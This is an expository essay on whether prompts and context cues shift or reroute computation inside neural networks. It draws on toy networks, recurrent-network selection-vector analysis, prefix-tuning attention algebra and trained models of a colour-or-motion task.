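# Does an instruction reroute a model's computation or only relocate it?

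## What it would mean for an instruction to relocate or reroute a computation

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text. Training ends before anyone uses the model, and an instruction changes the model's behaviour without changing anything training put in place. Given the same short story, a model may answer "a career" when asked for the topic and "joy" when asked for the emotion. The instruction could produce this difference in two broad ways. It relocates the computation if it only shifts the network's internal activity to a different place, while everything downstream responds to the story as it did before. It reroutes the computation if it changes which information the later parts of the network respond to, so that wording that had no effect on the answer to one question determines the answer to the other.

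Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked language models these two questions, about topic and emotion, for a fixed set of stories. People face the same problem. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give the example of a person who hears their name called in a crowded room. The same sound reaches the ear whatever the person's aim, but its location determines what they do if they want to turn towards the caller, while its frequencies determine what they do if they want to respond according to who is calling.

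### What stays fixed and what moves

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The internal state, the list of numbers that the units hold at one moment, still varies from one input to the next. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three neurons that fire once, twice and not at all in a brief window, which puts the state at (1, 2, 0). It also uses the example of a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. A pendulum's equation of motion never changes, but its next state depends on its current one, so a push from a finger sends it along a different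 path under the same equation. An instruction is like the push, because it changes the network's state while the weights, like the equation, stay the same.

In a recurrent network the units feed back on one another, so the state evolves over time:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the input and f is the rule that the weights set. The stimulus and the instruction both enter through u. In laboratory tasks the instruction is usually a context cue, a signal of which task rule applies. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed monkeys a cloud of moving coloured dots. The shape and colour of the point the monkeys kept their eyes on indicated whether to report the dots' motion or their colour. The group also trained a recurrent network on an analogous task and gave it the cue as two extra inputs, each 0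 or 1.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. Some layers process each token separately, while others consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream into another's. Within a head, one computation determines which tokens to copy from and a separate one determines what to copy. An instruction is also a series of tokens, so it can affect how the model processes the rest of the text only through heads that copy information from it,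 or from tokens that have already received that information.

A model with fixed weights can perform different computations depending on the state it is given. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) showed this with a looped transformer, which passes its state through the same few layers repeatedly. Their model followed arrows from node to node in a graph. They froze the layers and trained a small linear map to alter the state just before one further pass. One such map made that pass advance the answer by one node in 99.6% of cases on unfamiliar graphs, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another made the same pass advance the answer by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. These maps stretch and mix the state as well as shifting it, so the experiment is not a pure case of relocation. But the weights in that pass stayed the same, and the state entering it determined how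 far the answer moved.

### Two measurements

Relocation is a claim about differences between states. Pick a place in the network, say the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which is where Cheng and Kriegeskorte record. Note the state there for many stories under the topic question, note it again for the same stories under the emotion question, and subtract. If the instruction relocates the state, the subtraction yields the same displacement d for every story:

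x(emotion) = x(topic) + d

Cheng and Kriegeskorte call this map a translation. They estimate the displacement on one portion of the stimuli and test it on the rest. The condition is strong because d cancels when we subtract one story's state from another's, so the distances between stories cannot change. A cheerful story about a career and a bleak one that were close together under the topic question must stay equally close under the emotion question. If the stories have regrouped by emotion at that place in the network, more than relocation has happened by then.

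To test for rerouting one has to change something and watch what follows. Let x be the state of an earlier part of the network and F(x) the resulting state of a later part. For a small change δ,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Mδ

The matrix M, called the response map, is the derivative of F at x. It describes, to a linear approximation, how a small change in one part alters another. An instruction reroutes the computation between the two parts if M changes with the instruction while the stimulus stays the same. The stimulus must stay the same because in most networks M also varies with the stimulus, so a comparison across different stories would include that variation.

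Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, build such maps inside language models. Their prompts list three facts about invented names, such as whether an arrow from Perepoda to Botageto is present, and then ask about Fact 1 or Fact 2, so the two prompts differ by a single digit. They push the output of one attention head slightly in a chosen direction and then in the opposite one, measure the change in that head and in a later one, and compute a matrix that estimates the later change from the earlier. They do this once with the model as instructed and once after an edit that switches it to the other question. Because the pushes are finite, they give an average slope, which only approximates the derivative. Everything between the two heads keeps running during the measurement, so a changed map shows that the route between them has changed but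 not which component is responsible.

### A network with two channels

Suppose the stimulus is a pair of numbers, a and b, and the instruction is another pair, c1 and c2. The network computes

y = max(0, a − 10 + c1) + max(0, b − 10 + c2)

The function max(0, x) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units in many artificial networks apply this function. When a = 3 and b = 5, in context (10, 0) the a channel holds 3 and the b channel holds −5, which becomes 0, so y = 3. In context (0, 10) the a channel holds −7, which becomes 0, and the b channel holds 5, so y = 5. Raising a by 1 increases the output to 4 in context (10, 0) but leaves it at 5 in context (0, 10), because the a channel then holds −6, which also becomes 0. The response map from (a, b) to y is (1, 0) in the first context and (0, 1) in the second.

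Compare a network that simply adds:

y = a + b + c

With c = −5, the output for a = 3 and b = 5 is 3, and with c = −3 it is 5. The two-channel network produced the same two outputs, so we can tell the networks apart only by changing the stimulus.

| Network and context | a = 3, b = 5 | a = 4, b = 5 | a = 3, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, (10, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Two channels, (0, 10) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
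| Adding, c = −5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Adding, c = −3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In the adding network, the response map is (1, 1) for every value of c, so the context shifts the answer without changing how the answer depends on the other inputs.

Training can produce something like the two-channel network, which was not itself trained. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained small networks of max(0, x) units to classify a blob by its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. When the initial weights were small, the units between input and output came to represent the relevant position in each context and suppress the other. When the initial weights were large, those units represented both positions in both contexts, and most of the learning took place in the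 weights leading to the output. Closing the irrelevant channel is therefore one of several solutions, and the size of the initial weights affects which one a network finds.

### How a shift can reroute what follows

In the same example, the channels hold the pair (a − 10 + c1, b − 10 + c2) before the max function acts. Switching from context (10, 0) to context (0, 10) adds (−10, +10) to that pair for every possible stimulus. This is relocation in the strict sense, since all distances stay the same. After the max function, for values of a and b between 0 and 10, the pair is (a, 0) in the first context and (0, b) in the second, so the difference between them depends on the stimulus. A researcher who recorded the channels before the max function would correctly report relocation, while one who changed a slightly and measured y would correctly report rerouting.

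The bend in max(0, x) makes this possible. Its slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so a shift that crosses the bend changes how the unit responds to everything else. No shift can do that in a purely linear network, and not every shift does it in a nonlinear one. For example, moving the context from (10, 0) to (12, 0) raises y from 3 to 5 but leaves the response map at (1, 0). If the activation function is smooth, the slope changes gradually. Vyas and colleagues similarly describe a steady contextual input to a recurrent network as moving the network's operating point and so changing its response to its other inputs. The network that Mante and colleagues trained fits this description, since its activity occupied different places in the two contexts and the same brief pulse of motion shifted the decision in only one of them.

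Attention is another way a shift can change the route of a transformer's computation. A head scores the tokens available to it and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding a fixed vector to the query, the vector a head uses to score tokens, changes those shares unless it raises every token's score by the same amount. A constant displacement can therefore alter which tokens the head copies from. Mohapatra and Bassett also used a constant displacement, adding the same vector, whatever the facts were, to the state at an early layer of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. This relocation caused a rerouting, in which later heads came to respond mainly to Fact 2 even though the written question was still about Fact 1.

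So the question of whether an instruction relocates or reroutes a computation has an answer only for a stated place in the network, or for a stated pair of places with a route between them, and not for the network as a whole. A uniform shift at one layer is not evidence against rerouting in later layers. To conclude that an instruction *only* relocates, one would have to find the shift and also find that the later response maps stay the same.

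The distinction might bear on whether a model keeps following an instruction. Developers control language models largely through system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the conversation. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) points out that the effect of these prompts on the computation inside a transformer remains poorly understood, and it distinguishes prompts that a model merely encodes from prompts that restructure its processing. The toy networks suggest why this difference could matter. In the adding network, every increase in b changes the output, so enough irrelevant material can always cancel the instruction's effect. In the two-channel network under context (10, 0), b has no effect until it exceeds 10, after which it starts to change the output (with a = 3 and b = 12, y is 5 instead of 3). In these examples, rerouting resists irrelevant material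 better, up to a limit. But a competing instruction that adds (−10, +10) to the context reverses the original instruction completely. A large change in the response map might therefore predict that an instruction will survive distraction without predicting whether it will survive a competing instruction.

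## What the mathematics allows when the weights stay fixed

The two-channel network reroutes because the example gives it convenient numbers. Two derivations show how much of the same behaviour is possible in larger networks with fixed weights. The first covers recurrent networks that add up evidence over time, and it finds three ways a context can change what counts as evidence. The second, the best-known result on attention, covers a single attention layer of a transformer. It shows that a prompt cannot change how the layer divides its attention among the words of a text. Both derivations are correct, but their conclusions differ because the one on attention covers a much smaller part of the network.

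### How a pulse of evidence moves a recurrent network

A network that determines whether dots drift mostly left or right must add up the evidence as it arrives and hold the total during gaps. A line attractor makes this possible. The network's activity can rest at any point on the line and returns to the line if pushed off it. The position along the line represents the evidence so far. Researchers call the line's direction the choice axis because the position on it predicts the eventual choice.

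Close to a resting point, the rule dx/dt = f(x, u) is approximately linear:

dx/dt = Jx

Here x is the displacement from the resting point and J is the derivative of f there. Pagan and colleagues use this approximation to work out the lasting effect of a brief pulse of evidence that displaces the state by a vector i. J has a set of special directions, its eigenvectors, and a displacement along one of them grows or shrinks at its own rate μ without affecting the others. The pulse can therefore be broken into amounts along these directions:

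amount at time t = initial amount × exp(μt)

Along the line attractor μ is zero, so that amount never changes. The other rates are all negative (or have a negative real part, if the activity oscillates as it fades), so the other amounts disappear. What lasts is the amount of i that lay along the line attractor at the start. If the eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix V, with the line's direction first, the amounts are the entries of V⁻¹i. The first entry is the dot product of i with the first row of V⁻¹. That row is the selection vector s:

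lasting movement along the line = s · i

The selection vector usually points in a different direction from the line. To see why, take a state with two coordinates. The first is the position along the choice axis (1, 0), and the second is activity off the line:

dx₁/dt = k x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

As the off-line activity fades, it pushes the state along the line with strength k. After a pulse (i₁, i₂), the position along the line is i₁ + k i₂(1 − e⁻ᵗ), which settles at i₁ + k i₂. The selection vector is therefore (1, k). A pulse of (0, 1) does not move the state along the line when k = 0, but eventually moves it by one unit when k = 1. A context cue can change k without changing the weights, because J depends on the slopes of the network's units and the cue can alter those slopes.

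### Three ways for a context to change the effect of evidence

To select evidence, a network must let a pulse count for more when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Both the selection vector and the input vector may differ between the two contexts, so the quantity of interest is the difference between two dot products. Let Δ stand for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

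Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The change in the input, Δi, has a part parallel to the choice axis and a part at right angles to it, which gives three terms:

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

Pagan and colleagues call the three terms, in this order, direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation. In the two-coordinate system each of them can do the whole job alone:

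| Type of change | s, irrelevant → relevant | i, irrelevant → relevant | s · i | Difference between contexts just after the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) in both | (0, 1) → (1, 1) | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) in both | (1, −1) → (1, 0) | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 0) → (1, 1) | (0, 1) in both | 0 → 1 | 0 |

A network can also mix direct input modulation and selection vector modulation. If i changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1) while s changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the effect of the pulse rises from 0 to 2, and each mechanism contributes 1.

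The timing differences in the last column of the table affect behaviour. Direct input modulation separates the contexts at once, whereas the other two mechanisms take time because the difference appears only as the off-line activity fades. In the example of indirect input modulation, an irrelevant pulse first moves the state a full unit along the choice axis, and the state then drifts back. After 0.1 units of time, 90 per cent of the initial effect remains, so an irrelevant pulse that arrives this soon before the decision affects the choice almost as much as a relevant one. In such a network, irrelevant pulses affect the choice more when they come just before the decision than when they come early, a pattern that Pagan and colleagues looked for in rats.

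None of the three is pure relocation, in which the context would only start the network a distance d further along the line. The final position would then be d + s · i, with the same s · i in both contexts, so the network would be biased towards one answer but each pulse would have the same effect as before. In every row of the table, however, a pulse that has no lasting effect in one context moves the state by one unit in the other. The rows differ in where the response changes. Under input modulation, it changes between the stimulus and the decision circuit, and the circuit responds to its input as before. Under selection vector modulation, the circuit itself responds differently to the same input. A researcher who measured the response map only within the circuit would therefore find rerouting in the last row but miss it in the other two.

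The size of the signal that reaches the circuit does not reliably indicate whether it will have a lasting effect. With s = (1, 1), an input of (2, −2) has no lasting effect, even though it is almost three times as long as an input of (1, 0), which does have one. Pagan and colleagues give a counterexample of this type to studies that treat a weaker signal in decision regions as proof that the brain blocks irrelevant information early. The framework does allow complete early blocking, where the irrelevant input is zero, but whether this counts as direct or indirect input modulation depends on the direction of the relevant input.

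The split also depends on which variables describe the network. In a common type of recurrent network, external signals enter through fixed weights, so a pulse changes the units' summed inputs by the same vector in every context. If these sums describe the network, Δi = 0 and the whole difference between contexts must come from selection vector modulation. If the units' outputs are used instead, the pulse's effect depends on each unit's slope, which the context can change, so input modulation can appear even though the network and its behaviour are the same. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues used the first description, which could not have revealed input modulation in their networks.

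The derivation also assumes pulses small enough for the linear approximation and a choice axis that points the same way in both contexts. If the axis rotates, a fourth term appears. In a rank-one network, the recurrent connections respond to a single pattern of activity and feed back a single pattern. Such a network can use only input modulation, because selection vector modulation requires a rank of at least two.

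### What a prefix can do within one attention layer

The derivation for transformers starts from the way an attention head turns its scores into shares. It takes the exponential of each token's score and divides by the total. Suppose the exponentials for the tokens of a story add up to C, and one token with exponential c has the share a = c/C. Now put an instruction in front of the story, and let the exponentials for its tokens add up to P. The story token's share becomes

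c / (C + P) = (1 − λ) a, where λ = P / (C + P)

The number λ is the share of attention that the instruction takes, and every story token's share shrinks by the same proportion. If three story tokens had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the instruction takes half of the attention, their shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first still receives twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third.

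A head's output is the average of what it copies from the tokens, weighted by these shares. If h is the output for the story alone and b is the average of what the head copies from the instruction, then

new output = (1 − λ) h + λ b

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for prefix-tuning, which trains a few vectors and inserts them before the text at every layer while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. An ordinary prompt placed before the text is a special case of such a prefix, restricted to the vectors that real tokens produce, so prompts cannot do anything that prefixes cannot.

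In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used the formula to argue that a prefix, such as an instruction, cannot change the relative attention over the content and can only bias a layer's output in a fixed direction. For example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can alter that. They trained a small transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, and the head learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Retraining all the weights taught the model to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. The best prefix they could train reached 0 per cent, and the head still attended to the small numbers first.

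Even in this one layer, adding the instruction changes the output by λ(b − h), which depends on h, so the change is not a relocation. It pulls every output part of the way towards b, and if λ is the same for all stories, the distances between their outputs shrink by the factor 1 − λ. Replacing one instruction with another changes the output by λ(b₁ − b₂) if both take the same share λ, and this change does not depend on the story. Comparing two instructions, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte do, can therefore reveal a uniform displacement in a layer where comparing an instruction with no instruction would not.

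λ depends on the query, so it generally varies between stories and even between tokens in one story. He and colleagues therefore write it as λ(x). Suppose the exponentials of the story add up to 1 for each of two query tokens, while those of the instruction add up to 1 for the first and 9 for the second. The instruction then receives half of the attention at the first token and nine tenths at the second, so the output retains half of its original content at the first and only a tenth at the second. With a longer instruction, b can vary as well, because different queries can divide their attention differently among the instruction's tokens. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, though, this division hardly changed from one input to another.

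Most layers also have several heads, and the formula holds for each head separately. One head might copy where a sound came from and another who made it. An instruction that takes a tenth of the first head's attention and nine tenths of the second's would make the layer's responsiveness to location, relative to identity, nine times what it was. Another instruction could do the reverse. The ratios within each head stay fixed in both cases. So a prefix can reroute information even within a single layer, if training has already put the two kinds of information in separate heads.

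In a model whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens, an instruction placed after a story cannot affect the story's tokens. But the instruction's own tokens take in information from the story, so above the first layer b depends on the content. Petrov and colleagues therefore leave open whether a prompt placed after the text can do more than one placed before it.

### From one layer to the next

The fixed ratios depend on the instruction leaving the scores of the content tokens unchanged, which holds only in the first layer. In higher layers, the vectors that produce those scores already contain the instruction's effects from the layers below. Petrov and colleagues work out what follows for two attention layers with nothing in between. With a one-vector prefix, the second layer receives (1 − λ)t + λm for each token, where t is the token's first-layer output without the prefix, m is a fixed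 vector and λ is the share of m in the mixture. The score between two tokens is a product of their vectors, so it now includes terms that multiply m by the content of one token or the other. One of these terms raises the scores of content tokens that resemble m.

A prefix that only shrinks and shifts the outputs of one layer can change which token a query attends to most in the next. Suppose two content tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query token has the vector (1, 1), and the score is the plain dot product. Both content tokens score 1, so without a prefix they receive equal attention. Now suppose a prefix in the layer below takes half of the attention at every token, so that each output is the average of the original vector and m = (0, 4). The query becomes (0.5, 2.5), and the content tokens become (0.5, 2) and (0, 2.5). Their scores are 5.25 and 6.25, and the attention they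 receive relative to each other changes from 50:50 to 27:73. A prefix with m = (4, 0) reverses the ratio to 73:27.

The new terms are still limited because each depends on the content of only one of the two tokens, whereas retraining the weights can change how the model compares the two tokens' content. Petrov and colleagues concluded that prefixes are probably still much less flexible than retraining. The abstract of a workshop version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* describes prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full retraining, but the later version softens this to "potentially less expressive".

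In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the analysis of one layer does not carry over to deep models. They compared the final-layer attention of LLaMA2-7B-Chat with and without a trained prefix, after discarding the prefix tokens and rescaling the remaining shares to add up to one. This rescaling removes the factor 1 − λ exactly, so any remaining difference must come from changes in the scores. They found a considerable difference, but tested only two example inputs.

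Wang and colleagues also compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of states have the same geometry. The score was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 for 32 and 0.80 for 64. They treat it as an approximate measure of how much the attention pattern changed. This reads too much into the score, because uneven shrinking towards b would also lower it. But the calculation subtracts the average state first, so adding the same displacement to every state would have left the score at 1. The lower scores therefore show that by layer 18 these prefixes had done more than relocate the state.

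All of this is consistent with the algebra of Petrov and colleagues, who had already shown that a prefix can alter attention one layer up. The two groups disagree about why trained prefixes perform poorly in large models. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the prefix and the text competing for a fixed total of attention. If one is much longer than the other, it tends to take most of that attention.

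### How feed-forward units change the response map

Between attention layers, a transformer passes each token's vector through a feed-forward layer. In its simplest form this is

F(x) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + c₁) + c₂

Each unit in the middle is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the layer is linear, and its response map is

M = W₂ D W₁

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The weights W₁ and W₂ are the same for all inputs, but D depends on the state. A layer with ten units has up to 1,024 possible versions of D, and the layers of language models have thousands of units. The two-channel network of the previous section is a case with two units.

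An instruction that draws an attention head's attention can switch off a feed-forward unit that the story would otherwise keep on. Suppose the unit's input is 2 when the head's output comes from the story alone and −4 when it comes from the instruction alone. If the instruction takes a share λ of the attention, and we ignore everything else the unit receives, its input is 2(1 − λ) − 4λ. This falls to zero when λ is one third. Beyond that point the unit is off, and small changes in the story no longer pass through it. If the story alone produces an input of 8, the unit stays on until λ reaches two thirds. Whether the instruction switches the unit off therefore depends both on its share of the attention and on how strongly the story drives the unit.

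Petrov and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account. They trained a transformer with one layer and four heads on sequences of numbers, each followed by one of four results: the numbers in ascending order, in descending order, with one added to each, or with two added to each. Nothing in the input indicated which result would follow, so the model produced each about a quarter of the time. Placing a single trained vector in front of the sequence raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 per cent. They think that the heads prepare all four answers in parallel and that the bias from the prefix leads the feed-forward layer to pass on one. When plotted, the attention layer's outputs showed no relation to the coming answer without a prefix, but formed clusters when one was added.

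Current models mostly use smoother units. In Google's Gemma 3, each unit multiplies one linear function of its input by a smooth function of another (*Transmuting prompts into weights*, 2025), so its slope varies gradually with the state. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) holds a model's nonlinear factors, such as its attention shares, at the values they take for a given text, which leaves a linear map. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this map reproduced the model's output with an error of about one part in a million. Each map is specific to one input, and it differs from the response map because it ignores how a small change in the text would alter the fixed factors.

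### When a shift looks like a change of weights

A further result seems to settle the question in favour of rerouting. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that a transformer block with a context gives exactly the same output as the block without the context but with altered feed-forward weights. Let a be the attention output without the context, δ the change that the context causes in it, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer. Then

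W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

ΔW is the smallest weight change that has this effect, and it has rank one. It does not change the layer's response to any input orthogonal to a.

The equation holds for any displacement, including a uniform one, so it cannot distinguish relocation from rerouting. In a scalar example with W = 2 and δ = 1, the layer computes 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 for a token with a = 3, the same as applying a weight of 8/3 to 3. For a token with a = 6, it computes 2 × (6 + 1) = 14, the same as applying a weight of 7/3 to 6. The same displacement therefore corresponds to a different altered weight for each token. Dherin and colleagues state that the result is a mathematical equivalence and that the model never performs the computation with altered weights.

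Later papers extend the equation without removing this ambiguity. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers all token positions and later blocks, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) covers blocks like Gemma's. When a block also adds its input directly to its output, as transformer blocks do, the equivalent change consists of a matrix and a vector. *Transmuting prompts into weights* calls them a "thought matrix" and a "thought vector". Showing that an instruction acts like new weights in a substantial sense would require finding a single weight change that could replace it for many different tokens and texts.

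The distinction between a state and a set of weights is not always sharp. In linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the exponentials and the division, the earlier tokens combine into a matrix, and the model multiplies the current query by it. The context therefore serves as a weight matrix, and because there is no division, adding an instruction does not scale down the contributions of the text. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, contrast this with recurrent networks in which the past enters as a term added to the current input. They prove that a recurrent network can reproduce linear attention exactly if it can multiply its internal signals by one another. They also trained such a network, with 100 hidden units, to imitate a linear attention layer that worked on vectors of four numbers. After training, the network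 needed only 14 of those units, which matches the theoretical minimum of ten to store the context and four to hold the query.

### Which computations an instruction can reach

Nonlinear networks with fixed weights can thus change their response maps a great deal, but an instruction can use only what the weights make available. Part of this limit comes from the number of possible instructions. If the instruction, the question and the answer are each one token from a vocabulary of three, there are 27 ways to assign answers to questions, and the three possible instructions can select at most three of them. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one freely chosen vector, in place of the instruction token, can select any of the 27. The vector contains the whole table of answers, so the model only has to look up the right one. They later showed that, with suitable weights, a transformer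 with a prefix can approximate any function from sequences to sequences. These proofs concern weights designed for the purpose.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of real tokens. They prove that if the answers have a maximum length, a transformer can be built for almost any set of questions so that, for any desired set of answers, some prompt makes it give them. They also prove that without a maximum length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can reach every set of answers to a given accuracy, even with prompts whose length grows as a fixed power of the length of the answers. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists for a given transformer and task is, they show, NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

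Training narrows the range further, because it fixes how the state changes with each new token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the example of a network trained to predict the tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the task changes and every coin now has one of two known biases. No sequence of example tosses can adapt an ideal predictor of the original coins to the new task, because more tosses only concentrate its expectations around a single bias. Replacing the tosses with trained vectors improved the predictions but did not overcome the limit.

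Petrov and colleagues found a similar limit in a 40-layer model trained on the four number tasks. With a prefix of twelve vectors, the model could sort the numbers and then add one, a combination of two of its training tasks, with 93 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 1 per cent when it had to count how often each number occurred. In a smaller model, changing the weights directly, with the same number of trainable values as the prefix, gave 92 per cent accuracy on the counting task.

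These experiments used small models trained on a handful of tasks, and Petrov and colleagues do not claim that the same boundary holds for large language models, whose training covers far more skills. The algebra cannot be used to locate the boundary, because that depends on which separate heads and feed-forward units training has produced and how strongly an instruction acts on them. The recurrent derivation likewise leaves the mixture of its three terms open. Pagan and colleagues could build working networks with any mixture they chose, so success at the task does not show which mixture a network uses. The selection vector also cannot be observed directly in an animal, and their rat recordings could not separate a change in the circuit's dynamics from a change in its inputs.

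## Networks trained on laboratory tasks with a context cue

Researchers cannot observe an animal's selection vector, but they can calculate an artificial network's, because they know every weight and can set the activity to any state. They can also silence a unit, weaken a connection or inject a pattern of activity, and rerun the same trial. Much of the evidence on context cues therefore comes from recurrent networks that researchers train on simplified laboratory tasks. Training reduces the error in the network's answers but does not specify how the network should use the cue, so researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards.

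### The colour-or-motion task

Most of this work builds on the coloured-dots task that Mante and colleagues gave to two monkeys. The monkey watches red and green dots drift mostly left or mostly right for three-quarters of a second, then looks at one of two targets. Depending on the context, it earns a reward for choosing the target that matches either the main direction or the main colour. The strengths of the direction and colour signals vary at random, and the two signals often favour different targets, so the same dots can require opposite eye movements in different contexts.

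In the simulated version, every unit of the network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and the context cue. The output, a weighted sum of the units' activity, had to end at +1 or −1 depending on the relevant signal. After training, the irrelevant signal had no effect on the output, even though the cue did not weaken either signal on its way into the network.

To find out why, the group switched off the sensory signals and searched for states at which the activity would not change. In each context, these states formed an approximate line attractor with a stable end point for each choice. The two lines were nearly parallel but lay in different places, and only one existed at a time. Changing the cue therefore moved the network's activity from one line to the other.

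The group then started the network at one of these resting states and gave it a very brief pulse of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially pushed the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. The state then moved further in the same direction under the motion cue, but drifted back under the colour cue. This difference arose because the selection vector, all along each line, was parallel to the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one. The cue rerouted the computation by moving the activity to a region where the same weights responded to a different feature.

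A network can select a feature this way without gradually accumulating evidence. When Mante and colleagues trained a network with only strong signals and no internal noise, it formed no line attractor. Its activity started near an unstable point and quickly moved towards one choice or the other. The selection vector still determined which feature could influence the choice.

### What training tends to find

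Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 such networks from different random starting weights. Even under a description that can reveal input modulation, these networks were concentrated most densely near pure selection vector modulation, whereas the networks the group engineered covered the whole range of mixtures. Averaged over many trials, the activity of engineered networks of every type followed paths similar to those the group had recorded in animals.

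The concentration therefore reflects how training finds a solution, since the task permits many others. For the same reason, a trained network can match an animal's behaviour and average activity while using a different mechanism. Responses to single pulses were more informative. In 30 engineered networks, how quickly these responses diverged between the two contexts predicted how strongly the timing of the evidence affected the choice.

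This bias is a serious problem for neuroscience, and Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that trained networks show every solution a brain might use. The implication for language models is less clear. Language models are also trained by gradient descent, so a solution that it favours might be more common in them than in brains. But the 1,000 networks shared one simple design and one task, so they cannot show whether the preference carries over to transformers.

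### Eight nodes inside fifty units

A selection vector describes what a network does with a small pulse, but it does not identify the connections responsible. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for those connections in a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units trained on the colour-or-motion task. The network received the context cue only briefly, before a delay, so it had to hold the instruction in its activity until the dots appeared.

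Langdon and Engel modelled the activity y of the 50 units as a mixture of the activity x of only eight nodes:

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + max(0, wx + vu)

Each column of Q is one node's pattern across the 50 units. The matrix w holds the connections between the nodes, and v holds the connections from the input u. Context, colour, motion and choice had two nodes each. A fitting procedure adjusted the matrices until the eight nodes reproduced the full network's activity and choices. On test data, the nodes accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in the units' activity (r² = 0.96).

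In the fitted circuit, the nodes for red and for rightward motion excited the node for a right choice, and those for green and leftward motion excited the node for a left choice. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. As in the two-channel network, this inhibition pushed the irrelevant channel's input below zero, where max(0, x) is zero.

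Any circuit that performs the task must use the cue somehow, so a good fit might reveal more about the task than about the network. Langdon and Engel checked this in several ways. They shuffled the units' activity between types of trial and fitted new circuits, which still performed the task but whose connections resembled the original ones less closely. They also compared the circuit with the full network's connections W, which the fitting procedure had never used. If the circuit is really present in the network, then

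QᵀWQ ≈ w

The two sides had a correlation of 0.89.

The strongest test was whether damaging the circuit and making the equivalent change to the full network caused the same errors. In the eight-node circuit, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made colour affect the choice when only motion should have counted. The equivalent change to the full network alters many connections at once by adding a multiple of the matrix qᵢqⱼᵀ, where qⱼ is the pattern for the sending node and qᵢ is the pattern for the receiving node. This also made the full network respond to colour in the motion context. In both the circuit and the network, weakening the connection from the red node to the right-choice node made right choices rarer in the colour context.

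The damage to the inhibitory connections targeted the motion cue's influence on the colour pathway, not the network's representation of the cue. The network still received the cue, but irrelevant colour then affected its choice. A context signal in a network's activity is therefore not enough to show that the network will follow the instruction.

Information about the irrelevant feature can remain in a network without affecting its choices, as an experiment by Langdon and Engel shows. They trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to estimate the motion of the dots. The decoded motion signal was as strong in the colour context as in the motion context. But when they pushed the activity along the decoder's axis, the choices hardly changed. An equally large push along the circuit's own motion axis shifted the choices in the motion context. A researcher who relied on the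 decoder would have wrongly concluded that the network did not suppress irrelevant motion.

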